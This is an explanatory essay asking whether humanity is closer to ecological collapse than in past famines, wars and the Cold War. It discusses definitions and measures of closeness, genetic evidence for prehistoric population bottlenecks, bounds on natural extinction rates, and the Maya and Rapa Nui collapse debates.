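# Is humanity closer to ecological collapse than ever before? Today compared with past famines, wars and the Cold War nuclear threat

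## What it means to be close to ecological collapse

Ecological collapse is the breakdown of the natural systems that supply people with food, fresh water and a tolerable climate. It can happen to a single lake or, in principle, to most of the planet. Many scientists and campaigners think humanity is closer to collapse on that larger scale than ever before. By comparison, earlier generations faced famines and wars that killed tens of millions, and four decades in which two governments could have started a nuclear war at short notice.

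Some warnings describe the condition of the planet, while stronger ones predict what will happen to people. In *World scientists' warning to humanity*, a letter due to appear in the journal *BioScience*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues declare a "planetary emergency". They write that people have pushed the Earth system (the linked air, oceans, ice, land and living things) out of the conditions that supported civilization for millennia. On 1 October 2026 the sign-on page, *Endorse the World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, showed 8,737 validated signatures from 127 countries. According to *The 2025 state of the climate report* (2026), 2024 was the hottest year on record and probably hotter than the peak of the last warm period between ice ages, about 125,000 years ago. The Australian science writer Julian Cribb went further early in 2026, just after the keepers of the Doomsday Clock had moved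 it to 85 seconds to midnight. He wrote in Pearls and Irritations that the "apocalypse of civilisation" was closer than at any point in human history. That prediction doesn't follow from the condition of the planet without further argument.

The claim that humanity is close to ecological collapse is also hard to test. Nobody has observed a global collapse, so nobody knows what the period just before one looks like. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, point out that an outcome as extreme as extinction would require events that have been very rare in history or have never happened. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, finds that researchers have no proven method for telling when a crisis could become a global calamity. People who argue about the claim also often mean different things by "collapse" and by "close".

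### Kinds of collapse

An ecosystem collapses when it passes a threshold and loses its essential structure or function, perhaps for good. The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. A 2013 paper, *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, uses the Aral Sea in Central Asia as an example. Until 1960, inflow from two rivers balanced the water lost to evaporation, and the sea held about 20 species of freshwater fish and more than 150 species of invertebrates. Irrigation then diverted water from the rivers. By 2005 the sea had shrunk to a fraction of its volume and become ten times as salty, its reedbeds had disappeared, and surveys found only 28 aquatic species. According to the paper, the ecosystem collapsed well before the water ran out, though the exact moment is uncertain.

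Someone always has to choose the threshold for ecological collapse. *Using multiple lines of evidence to assess the risk of ecosystem collapse* (2017) sets it at less than 1 per cent live coral cover for the Mesoamerican Reef, and cautions that a different threshold can change the result of such an assessment.

Global ecological collapse means a loss of ecosystem functions severe enough to cut off food or water for a large share of humanity. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, from the Swedish organisation Global Challenges Foundation, describes how the Aral Sea shrank by 90 per cent, devastating livelihoods across the region and damaging public health. That collapse was regional, and food supplies elsewhere continued. A global collapse might come slowly, as many ecosystems failed together, or quickly, after a nuclear war. The Cold War nuclear threat was therefore also an ecological one, since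 smoke from a nuclear war could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years.

Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of population, political order or economic complexity. A 2023 article, *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, divides the idea into a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide food, housing and security, and a threshold below which basic functions fail. A global ecological collapse seems likely to cause societal collapse in many places, but it has no precedent, and the closest evidence comes from milder, local events. Kemp describes two similar droughts at Caracol, a Maya city-state in what is now Belize. The city came through one with few signs of breakdown, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference appears to be that war and inequality were by then destabilizing Caracol.

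A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets two thresholds, deaths of 10 and 25 per cent of the world's population, and both also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that means 830 million or about 2.1 billion deaths. The paper acknowledges that the thresholds are partly arbitrary, with only the lower one marking a loss that has precedents. Most societal collapses fall far below both. For instance, drought seems to have contributed to the end of the Khmer Empire in Southeast Asia, but most of humanity lived elsewhere and did not notice.

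Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even a very large catastrophe might cause neither. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, leaving roughly 3 billion alive. They think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with the next threat.

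Authors disagree about the second half of that definition. The philosopher Toby Ord speaks of threats to humanity's "longterm potential" and would leave the question of what that potential is to a long worldwide reflection after the dangers have passed. Kemp objects that no one can reduce the risk to something still undefined. He adds that an older version of the definition counts any failure to reach full technological mastery as an existential loss, so a decision to stop economic growth and live within ecological limits would qualify. The objection has less force against extinction, which would end humanity's potential however it is defined. The term "existential risk" is also used inconsistently. *The existential risk space of climate change*, from 2022, notes that it can mean either a subset of global catastrophic risk or the same thing.

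### Four measures of closeness

Once the outcome is settled, "close" can still refer to at least four quantities:

1. Disturbance: how far people have pushed the Earth system from its earlier state. Temperature records belong here, and so do the "planetary boundaries", limits that scientists have proposed for human pressure on nine Earth-system processes.
2. Present deaths: how many people are dying now who would have lived without the crisis.
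3. Annual probability: how likely a catastrophe is in a given year.
4. Reach and permanence: how much of humanity a catastrophe would affect, and whether anyone could undo it.

These don't have to rise and fall together. Imagine two islands with a million people each. On the first, seawater is seeping into the soil and has already ruined a third of the fields, and hunger kills 500 more people a year than it used to. The salt can't be stopped or removed, so the deaths will almost certainly continue for a century and reach 50,000. On the second, the fields are sound and nobody is going hungry, but each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that a volcano erupts and kills 800,000 people within days. The soil would recover in a decade or two.

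The salt island is clearly in more trouble by disturbance or present deaths, and the volcano island by annual probability of a sudden catastrophe. Averaging doesn't settle the matter. The volcano's expected toll for the coming year is 4,000 (800,000 divided by 200), eight times the salt's, but the volcano will most likely kill no one in the next hundred years. Reach and permanence also give different answers, since the eruption would kill sixteen times as many people as the salt, but only the salt ruins the land for good. Calling one island "closer to collapse" tells a listener very little until the speaker names the measure. Much of the argument about whether today is more dangerous than 1962 has the same problem, because one side points to the state of the planet and the other to the chance of a war.

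Annual probabilities also accumulate, though not by simple addition. Suppose an event has probability p each year, the same every year, and that one year's outcome has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that the event happens at least once in n years is whatever remains:

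1 − (1 − p)^n

For the volcano, p is 0.005. The formula gives about 5 per cent over ten years and about 39 per cent over a hundred, rather than the 50 per cent found by adding up the years. So a danger that looks negligible in any one year can become considerable if it lasts. The same arithmetic makes survival weak evidence of safety. Of a hundred such islands, about 61 would reach the end of the century unharmed, and their people might well conclude that the volcano had never been much of a threat. Real probabilities rise and fall, so the total risk is 1 minus the product of the separate chances of getting through each year.

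### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

The size of a disturbance does not by itself determine how many people die. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses separate terms for a disturbance and the harm it may cause. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems. When the harm comes from a changing climate, risk depends on the hazard (the flood or drought itself), exposure (the people, farms and buildings in its way) and vulnerability (how badly they suffer). Under this guidance, IPCC authors should not write "flood risk" if they mean only that rivers flood more often. Changes in society can even affect whether the risk rises or falls.

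Response is the fourth element. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report describes the other three as "shaped by responses", and Kemp and colleagues list response alongside them. The idea is still rather vague, as *Making sense of response* argued in 2025, but it covers both policies and what people do for themselves. Responses can make things worse. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but if a war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, Kemp warns, warming that would otherwise have taken decades would arrive within years.

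Weather disasters are the clearest case of hazards increasing while deaths fall. *Weather-related disasters increase five-fold in 50 years but deaths fall* (Symonds, 2021) summarises a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) atlas covering 1970 to 2019. Recorded disasters rose fivefold over those years, while deaths fell almost threefold and averaged 115 a day across the whole period. A 2023 WMO update, *Economic costs of weather-related disasters soars but early warnings save lives*, reports 22,608 deaths for 2020 and 2021 combined, or about 31 a day. Cyclones once killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in Bangladesh and Myanmar, and the WMO credits early warnings and disaster management with ending losses on that scale.

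Better reporting accounts for part of the fivefold rise, so the hazard itself grew less than fivefold. More importantly, the disaster record is good evidence about brief, local hazards but much weaker evidence about a lasting loss of food or water. A warning can get people out of a storm's path, but it can't supply grain after harvests have failed on several continents at once.

Vulnerability can also turn a moderate hazard into a deadly one. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that knocks out the power and leaves people unprotected in the heat wave that follows. Kemp therefore concludes that no hazard is an existential risk by itself. An equal and cooperative world might survive ecological conditions that would destroy a divided one.

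### Committed damage

Nuclear war and ecological decline also differ in speed. Missiles cross between continents in about half an hour, so a full exchange could be over within hours, with cooling and famine in the following years. Ecological harm can appear decades or more after its cause. Damage is called "committed" when past actions have made it unavoidable but nobody feels it yet.

The length of the lag depends on the ecosystem. The UK government's assessment estimates that collapse, once it starts, would take about 10 years in the coral reefs of South East Asia, 50 to 100 years in the Amazon rainforest and 50 to 1,000 years in the Himalayas. It also reports a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50 per cent in British intelligence usage) that the world has already crossed some thresholds unnoticed. The thresholds may equally be further off than scientists think. Ripple and colleagues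 suspect that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets may have passed their thresholds. According to Kemp, warming of about 2 °C would probably make the ice loss in West Antarctica irreversible, and the ice would not regain its present form even if temperatures later fell back to today's level.

This matters for all four measures, but most for present deaths and annual probability. A nuclear crisis can end in two weeks, and if it ends peacefully, the immediate danger falls. Negotiation can't restore an ice sheet that has passed its threshold, yet there may be no present deaths to count. Anyone who estimates the annual probability of ecological catastrophe also has to specify whether they mean the year the ice passes the point of no return or the year the sea floods the farmland, because the two may be centuries apart.

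## Genetic evidence on how close humans have come to extinction

If humans ever came close to dying out, it was probably in prehistory, when there were far fewer of them. Few bones or tools survive from that time, so the evidence comes largely from the DNA of people alive today. Researchers have used it to argue for two near-extinctions, both disputed, one about 900,000 years ago and one about 74,000 years ago, after the eruption of Toba in Indonesia.

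### How living people's genomes reveal past population size

Everyone carries two copies of nearly every stretch of DNA, one from each parent. Any two copies of the same stretch descend from a single ancestral copy, and geneticists call the point where their lineages join coalescence. Coalescence tends to be more recent in a small population because there are fewer parents to inherit from. If N people breed, they carry 2N copies, so two copies in the next generation have a 1 in 2N chance of descending from the same one. On average, two copies coalesce 2N generations back.

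The more two copies of a stretch of DNA differ, the older their common ancestor, so counting the differences roughly dates that ancestor. Mutations accumulate along both lines of descent, and one widely used estimate puts the rate in each line at about 1.2 per 100 million letters of DNA per generation. In a steady population of 10,000, the two lines together span about 40,000 generations, so the copies should differ at about one letter in 2,100.

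Each generation also reshuffles its parents' DNA, so different stretches of one person's genome trace back to different ancestors. If an unusual number of those ancestors lived in the same period, the population was probably small at the time. *PSMC-FAC* explains how a widely used method called PSMC reconstructs population history from a single genome in this way. Other methods compare many people and count how many of them carry each mutation. This tally, called the "site frequency spectrum", reduces thousands of genomes to a short list of numbers, which makes it quick to analyse but discards a lot of information. Researchers have to assume a generation time and a mutation rate to convert any of these results into years.

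The N in these calculations is the "effective population size", which can be very different from a head count. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* defines it as the size of an idealized population that has the same genetic drift (random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next) as the real one. In the idealized population, everyone mates at random and has the same chance of leaving offspring. In real populations, those chances are less equal. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives the example of ten parents with 75 offspring between them. The effective size is about ten if each parent has five or ten offspring, but less than two if two of the parents produce all 75.

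Effective size averages about 10 per cent of the head count across a wide range of species, according to *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock*, but the median for more than 500 livestock breeds is 3 per cent. Nobody knows the ratio for early humans. At 10 per cent, an effective size of 1,280 would mean nearly 13,000 people.

### A possible crash 900,000 years ago

That figure of 1,280 comes from Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. A bottleneck is a sharp reduction in population that also removes much of its genetic variety. The team analysed the genomes of 3,154 people from 10 African and 40 non-African populations with a new method called FitCoal. It calculates the site frequency spectrum that a given population history would produce and compares it with the observed spectrum. It starts with a constant population size, then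 allows more and more changes until it finds the best fit.

For all 10 African populations, the best-fitting history included a crash. Effective size fell from about 98,000 to about 1,280 around 930,000 years ago, a loss of 98.7 per cent, and stayed there for some 117,000 years, or about 4,900 generations. Estimates of the low point ranged from 770 to 2,030. A crash that long should leave a strong mark on the genome. At an effective size of 1,280, two lines of descent traced back in time have a 1 in 2,560 chance of meeting in a common ancestor in each generation. Roughly 85 per cent of the pairs still separate when the recovery began would therefore meet during the crash. In a population of 98,000, only 2 or 3 per cent would meet over the same period.

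Hu and colleagues think climate change probably caused the bottleneck. Around 900,000 years ago, ice ages became longer and more severe, the sea surface cooled, and a long drought seems to have set in across Africa and Eurasia. Very few human fossils date from between 950,000 and 650,000 years ago. *Hominin population bottleneck coincided with migration from Africa* (2024) uses the ages of early human sites in Eurasia to date the bottleneck to about the same time, and suggests that people spread out of Africa during it.

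This argument rests on timing, though, and the archaeology can also support the opposite view. Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum, who reviewed the genetic paper, noted that people occupied several sites during the supposed crash. Ashworth reports in *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that Stringer thought this could mean there was no bottleneck, or that it affected only part of the human population. In a commentary quoted by Popular Archaeology, Stringer and his colleague Ashton write that the effects on the wider population were probably limited or short-lived. Other kinds of humans, such as *Homo erectus* in East Asia, were alive at the time, so even if the crash happened, it may have threatened our own ancestors without bringing all humans close to extinction.

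### The dispute over the method

FitCoal did not directly detect the crash in any of the 40 non-African populations. That is odd, because the ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago would have affected the ancestors of both. Hu and colleagues suggested that because only a small group left Africa, fewer lines of descent reach back far enough to record the crash. When they simulated a population with both a crash and a later exodus, FitCoal missed the crash. A modified analysis then found a crash in 19 of the 40 non-African populations, with an effective population size of about 1,450. The explanation is plausible, but it also shows that the signal is faint.

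Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether FitCoal could find a crash that had never happened. They used another program, mushi, to look for a smoother population history that would produce nearly the same spectrum as the proposed crash, and found one with only a mild decline. Two established methods roughly recovered this smoother history from genomes simulated under it. FitCoal reported a sharp, severe bottleneck, even though it was given the exact spectrum expected from the smoother history so that random noise could not affect the result.

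In February 2025, Cousins and Durvasula's *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* compared the proposed crash with a model that also assumed a single, randomly mating ancestral population but had no bottleneck. The model without the bottleneck fitted the data better. This weakens the case for the crash more than an equally good fit would have, because that case depends on the crash being the best fit.

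The original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which checked FitCoal and mushi against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories of the spectrum, while mushi's estimates were off by a factor of about 100. When the team simulated genomes with a real crash, only FitCoal detected it.

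The reply weakens the evidence from mushi, but it doesn't fully answer Deng and colleagues, who were testing whether FitCoal detects crashes that never happened. Errors in mushi could mean that their smoother history resembles the real data less closely than they thought. Those errors wouldn't explain why FitCoal found a crash in that history, unless the spectrum supplied to it was also wrong. Aylwyn Scally, a geneticist at Cambridge, raised a broader objection in an interview with Taub (2024), in *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*. When researchers trace lines of descent back a few hundred thousand years, most have already merged, so living people's DNA contains little information about earlier periods. He argued that if only one method detects a signal, its inventors need to explain why the others can't.

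Population structure complicates all these results. If early humans lived in two groups that rarely met, copies of a gene in different groups would rarely share a recent ancestor. Coalescence would slow down, and the population would look larger than it was. When the groups mixed again, the population would seem to shrink even if the number of people had not changed. For any history of size changes in a single population, some divided population of constant size would produce exactly the same pattern of coalescence between pairs of gene copies.

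Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, tried to separate the two explanations by also using how coalescence dates change along the genome. Their best model has two ancestral populations that split about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80 and 20 per cent of modern ancestry. The model includes a strong bottleneck, and they could not get a comparable fit without one. But the bottleneck affects only the larger contributor and comes just after the split, more than half a million years before the date that Hu and colleagues proposed. The other population had an effective size of about 39,000.

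The critics have the stronger case so far, mainly because a model without the crash fits the data better and other methods do not detect it. A severe bottleneck at some point in the last two million years remains quite possible. The figure of 1,280 is a contested estimate of the number of breeding individuals, not of everyone alive.

### The Toba eruption

The eruption of Toba, on Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago was one of the largest of the past few million years. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it caused a "volcanic winter" of about six years, followed by a thousand years of severe cold. He suggested that most modern humans died and that the rest survived mainly in a few tropical refuges. This would explain why people today have surprisingly low genetic diversity.

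Archaeologists have since found places where people seem to have survived the eruption. At Jwalapuram in southern India, Michael Petraglia and colleagues reported in 2007 that the stone tools above a layer of Toba ash were similar to those below it. No human fossils were found with the tools, so it isn't certain that *Homo sapiens* made them. The evidence from Pinnacle Point, on the coast of South Africa, is better. In 2018 Eugene Smith and colleagues identified microscopic glass from Toba there, among layers of hearths and tools that show people lived at the site before, during and after the eruption. In 2024 John Kappelman and colleagues described a site in the Ethiopian lowlands, Shinfa-Metema 1, where the same kind of glass coincides with a drier climate. The inhabitants responded by eating more fish, perhaps because the shrinking river left fish trapped in pools.

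A handful of sites can't rule out heavy losses elsewhere, and researchers still disagree about how far Toba cooled the planet. However, the sites are thousands of kilometres apart, and their inhabitants were not all sheltering in tropical forest. Migration can also explain the low genetic diversity outside Africa. Ashworth notes that only a small group of *Homo sapiens* left the continent, carrying only a fraction of the species' genetic diversity. Such a bottleneck can appear in DNA without a mass death. Toba may well have been a disaster for some populations, but the evidence that it nearly ended the species is now weak.

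### A bound on natural extinction

The length of time that humans have survived also limits how dangerous nature can have been. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to bound the annual probability of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the rate of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is:

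e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about 10 per cent, which makes a lower rate likely but far from certain. Both figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be well below them. In the paper's simplest model, allowing for the fact that only survivors can do the calculation changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

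Counting from two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* began, tightens the second limit to 1 in 870,000. This figure deserves less weight because several *Homo* species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, went extinct even though the genus survived.

The method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or diminished over the whole period. Asteroids and volcanoes qualify, but nuclear weapons and industrial greenhouse gas emissions do not, because neither existed for nearly all of those 200,000 years. A shorter record gives a much weaker limit. The same 10 per cent standard, applied to the 81 years since 1945, would exclude only annual extinction probabilities above about 1 in 35. Some dangers are also hard to classify, such as a new disease that might emerge naturally and then spread around the world through air travel.

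If the extinction rate varied, the limit applies to its average, so a long and mostly safe history could still contain some very dangerous periods. Suppose the annual probability of extinction was 1 in 1,000 for one thousand years. Humans would have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving that period, yet it would add only 1 in 200,000 to the average annual probability over 200,000 years. The limit is therefore compatible with a severe bottleneck.

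All of this evidence concerns the annual probability of extinction. By that measure, small, scattered prehistoric populations may have been closer to extinction than any people since, because a series of droughts or epidemics could have killed the few thousand survivors. Hu and colleagues proposed a loss of 98.7 per cent, which today would leave about 108 million people alive. The suspected causes of the prehistoric declines were an ice age and a volcano, and nobody has suggested that the people who lived through them had damaged their own environment.

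## Archaeological and climate records of regional collapses

Writers who warn of ecological collapse often cite two peoples who may have ruined their own land: the Maya, whose cities emptied in the ninth and tenth centuries, and the settlers of Rapa Nui (Easter Island), who lost their forest and supposedly destroyed themselves. Researchers now have much better records of rainfall, vegetation and population for both places. Given these records, Rapa Nui mostly doesn't look like a case of societal collapse. The Maya cities still do, though drought was only part of the cause.

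### How researchers reconstruct rainfall, forests and population

Stalagmites form where water drips onto a cave floor and leaves minerals behind. Some add a visible layer each year, as trees add rings, and the layers preserve oxygen from the rain. In Yucatán, rain contains a larger share of heavy oxygen atoms in dry seasons and drought years, so a run of layers with unusually heavy oxygen suggests a drought. Researchers date the layers by measuring their uranium and thorium. Uranium dissolves in the dripping water and enters the stone, where it slowly decays into thorium. Thorium barely dissolves, so most of it must have formed inside the stalagmite, and older layers contain more of it. Iannone, Chase and Chase (2016) rank stalagmites among the most important sources of detailed climate history because this dating method is so accurate.

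The most finely dated record of the Maya decline comes from James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*. They took a stalagmite from a shallow cave, counted 186 yearly layers about a millimetre thick, and drilled roughly a dozen samples from each, enough to tell the wet season from the dry. The main sequence runs from 871 to 1021 CE, give or take six years. The team also collected rain above the cave and drips inside it for a year, and found that rain took about a month to seep through. Their method could identify dry years but not measure rainfall in millimetres.

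Lake sediments usually offer less detail. James, quoted by Courthouse News, called them "great when you want to look at the big picture". One Yucatán lake contains layers of gypsum, a mineral that settles out when evaporation concentrates the water. Sediments can also hold leaf wax. The ratio of heavy to light hydrogen in this wax follows that of the rain the plants absorbed, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What Really Happened on Easter Island*. Pollen in the same mud comes from plants that grew nearby, so a long decline in palm pollen indicates a shrinking palm forest.

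Population is harder to reconstruct. Few early societies left a census, so archaeologists often count radiocarbon dates instead, since more people should leave behind more charcoal, bone and food waste to date. Each radiocarbon measurement gives a range of likely calendar years, and the sum of these ranges should rise and fall with the population, but it can also change for other reasons. The amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied over time, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert their measurements to calendar years. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, explain that one common way of processing the dates creates false spikes wherever the calibration curve is steep. The drop after a false spike can easily pass for a crash. Even a real drop doesn't necessarily mean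 that people died, since they may have moved away.

Dating error makes it easy to match a drought to almost any decline. James and colleagues found eight droughts of three years or more in 150 years, or about one every 19 years. If archaeologists can date the end of a city only to within 20 years either way, the resulting 40-year window would contain about two such droughts on average. If droughts came at random, the window would contain at least one about 88 per cent of the time, even if drought had nothing to do with the city's end.

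### The Classic Maya

Between about 800 and 1000 CE, people abandoned many of the large cities in the southern Maya lowlands. Political power moved north, and rulers gradually stopped putting up dated monuments. The longest drought in the stalagmite record lasted 13 years, from about 929 to 942, while the longest in Yucatán's written records between 1500 and 1900 lasted ten. Famines after failed maize harvests in the colonial period reduced the Maya population by an estimated 20 to 50 per cent, and the worst losses followed two droughts between 1648 and 1653.

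However, some northern cities grew while the southern ones emptied, even though the north is drier. Northern cities also fared differently from one another. Uxmal depended on reservoirs and cisterns because its people couldn't easily reach the groundwater. Its dated inscriptions cover only 895 to 907, a period with two multi-year droughts. Its political system seems to have ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. Chichén Itzá collected tribute from much of northern and central Yucatán. Its older district declined during the same series of droughts, but a newer one flourished into the late 900s and declined only in the following century, during an even longer dry period.

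James and colleagues suggest that tribute may have helped Chichén Itzá cope. Luck may also have helped, since multi-year droughts became rarer after 942, just as the city was recovering. The chronology of both cities remains in dispute. The end of inscriptions is a poor measure of how many people survived, because it marks the end of a kind of government, and people may have stayed for decades afterward.

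Caracol survived one drought but not a second, a difference Kemp attributes mainly to war and inequality. The evidence comes from *Path Dependency in the Rise and Denouement of a Classic Maya City* (Chase and Chase, 2014), by two archaeologists who have spent decades excavating there. The site had thin soil and no natural surface water. Its people built reservoirs and eventually covered some 130 square kilometres with terraces that held soil and moisture.

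The first of the two droughts lasted from about 490 to 580. In 562 Caracol won its independence from the city of Tikal in a war, and its rulers shared the proceeds. Ordinary households obtained obsidian, jade and painted pottery from distant places, and about a fifth of the population had decorative inlays in their teeth. Newcomers arrived, probably attracted by this prosperity, and the population roughly tripled to more than 100,000 by the year 700.

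The second drought lasted from about 754 to 798. Caracol again went to war, but this time a new elite kept the gains. Chase and Chase infer this partly from the elite's use of different pottery from everyone else. Builders concentrated on the palaces and the city centre and did not maintain the wider infrastructure. They left several large projects unfinished, perhaps because fewer people were willing to work on them. By the end of the ninth century the centre had burned, and much of the population left soon afterwards.

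War alone can't explain the difference, because Caracol fought in both periods and benefited from war in the first. Inequality is a more plausible explanation, but it wasn't the only change. By the second drought the city had about three times as many people, and most of the land still free for terraces was steep and far from the centre. Keeping the terraces fertile also took more and more labour. The city had invested so much in one way of farming that it found it very hard to adopt another, which Chase and Chase call "path dependency". People left Caracol about a century after the second drought ended, so the drought may have weakened the city without directly causing its abandonment.

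### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is a volcanic island of 164 square kilometres, more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesians settled it in about 1200 and carved the giant stone statues known as moai. The American geographer Jared Diamond made it the best-known example of ecological self-destruction. In *Easter's End*, an article for Discover magazine, Diamond (1995) called the island "Earth writ small" and wrote that its people wiped out their forest, drove their plants and animals to extinction and descended into chaos and cannibalism.

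According to this "ecocide" theory, the population reached about 15,000 before famine and war killed most of the islanders in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there. If the theory is right, only 10 to 20 per cent of the population was left.

A loss that large should show up in the DNA of later islanders. For *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 people whose remains collectors had taken to Paris by 1935. Most or all were probably born before the 1860s, when raids and disease devastated the island. The team measured how often variants at different points in the genome occurred together. In a small population, people share many recent ancestors, so variants stay in the same combinations more often than by chance.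 The results suggested that a small founding population grew steadily, with no crash in the 1600s.

To check this, the researchers simulated genomes under many possible histories and analysed them in the same way. Histories in which a crash left only 10 to 50 per cent of the islanders alive did not match the real genomes. The best match had no crash. The supposed crash would have happened only a few generations before these people were born, so it is much easier to detect than a bottleneck 900,000 years ago. Fifteen genomes can't exclude a smaller decline, though, and Rull (2024), who draws on pollen records, also considers minor declines possible.

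Radiocarbon dates are less decisive. Lima and colleagues used them to argue for population collapses in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. DiNapoli and colleagues replied that the first collapse followed a false spike of the kind described above. They analysed 201 dates from 47 deposits and tested four models of population growth, three of which allowed for effects of deforestation, drier conditions or both. All four showed steady growth until Europeans arrived in 1722, but they fitted the dates about equally well, so the sample was probably too small to tell whether deforestation or drought had slowed that growth.

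Other researchers have asked whether the island could ever have fed 15,000 people. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones sheltered the plants, kept the soil moist and added nutrients. An earlier satellite survey estimated that these gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, and a later study used that estimate to calculate that more than 16,000 people could have lived on the island. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, repeated the survey with infrared images that distinguish better between kinds of soil and rock, and trained a computer model on gardens they had identified on the ground. The model found only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. The earlier survey had apparently mistaken roads, lava flows and ordinary vegetation for gardens.

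Davis and colleagues estimate that the gardens could feed about 2,000 people, or 3,000 with fish and other crops. The match with the European estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because the range is wide. Depending on soil nitrogen and how long the fields lay fallow, the gardens alone could have fed about 700 to 3,900 people, or roughly 1,100 to 5,900 with the same allowance for other food. Modern building and farming have disturbed about 25 square kilometres of the island and may have destroyed some gardens. If gardens were as common there as elsewhere, the total garden area would still be only about 0.9 square kilometres. A population of 15,000 therefore looks very unlikely.

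DiNapoli, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo worked on both the radiocarbon study and the garden survey, and Hunt and Lipo have long opposed the ecocide theory. In *Respect versus contempt for evidence*, Flenley, Butler and Bahn accused Hunt and Lipo of choosing their evidence selectively and ignoring the testimony of early visitors. The genomes matter so much partly because they are a different kind of evidence and come from a different team. Seth Quintus, an archaeologist who was not involved in the radiocarbon work, told Scientific American that it added to a growing body of evidence from the past decade.

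Rapa Nui's deforestation, however, was real. According to Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025), an estimated 15 million palms once covered the island. In 1722, Europeans saw only a few isolated trees among grass and shrubs. Researchers still disagree about how much of the deforestation people caused directly. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, argue that rats ate the palms' seeds while people cleared the trees. In their model, rats could multiply to 11.2 million within 47 years, and the forest could not regenerate once they were eating 95 per cent of the seeds. Other researchers think the rats made little difference. The settlers were responsible either way, since the rats came on their boats, but Diamond's image of islanders knowingly felling the last palm may be wrong.

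Deforestation on Rapa Nui (Easter Island) did not necessarily reduce the food supply. DiNapoli and colleagues found no evidence that palms were an important part of the diet, and clearing them made room for gardens. Wood was harder to replace. Without large timber, the islanders could no longer build ocean-going canoes, so they could not leave or keep in contact with other islands.

Rapa Nui society also changed before Europeans arrived. Stein, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, analysed hydrogen isotopes in leaf waxes from two wetlands and found that a long drought began in about 1550. They estimate that annual rainfall fell by 600 to 800 millimetres; the island now gets about 1,100. The size of the drop is uncertain, because rainfall explains only about a quarter of the yearly variation in the hydrogen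 signal in modern records, but the signal shifted in both wetlands at about the same time. As the drought went on, the islanders built fewer stone platforms for their statues, and a new system emerged in which men won a chief's power through a ritual athletic contest. Stein and colleagues accept that the population stayed stable throughout, so this looks like a political change without mass deaths.

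The documented population crash began later, in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the islanders. Smallpox then reduced the population to about 110, a loss of more than 95 per cent if it had started at 3,000.

### Studies of many societies

Two famous cases can't show how often environmental stress leads to collapse. Kemp writes that minor climate shifts appear to have helped bring down dozens of states, including the Assyrian and Western Roman empires, while many others withstood similar stress. Nobody knows what share of stressed societies collapsed, partly because researchers are drawn to spectacular ruins. Suppose that 100 societies suffer a severe drought and ten collapse. If historians study all ten but only five of the survivors, two-thirds of their cases will be collapses, although the true share is one in ten.

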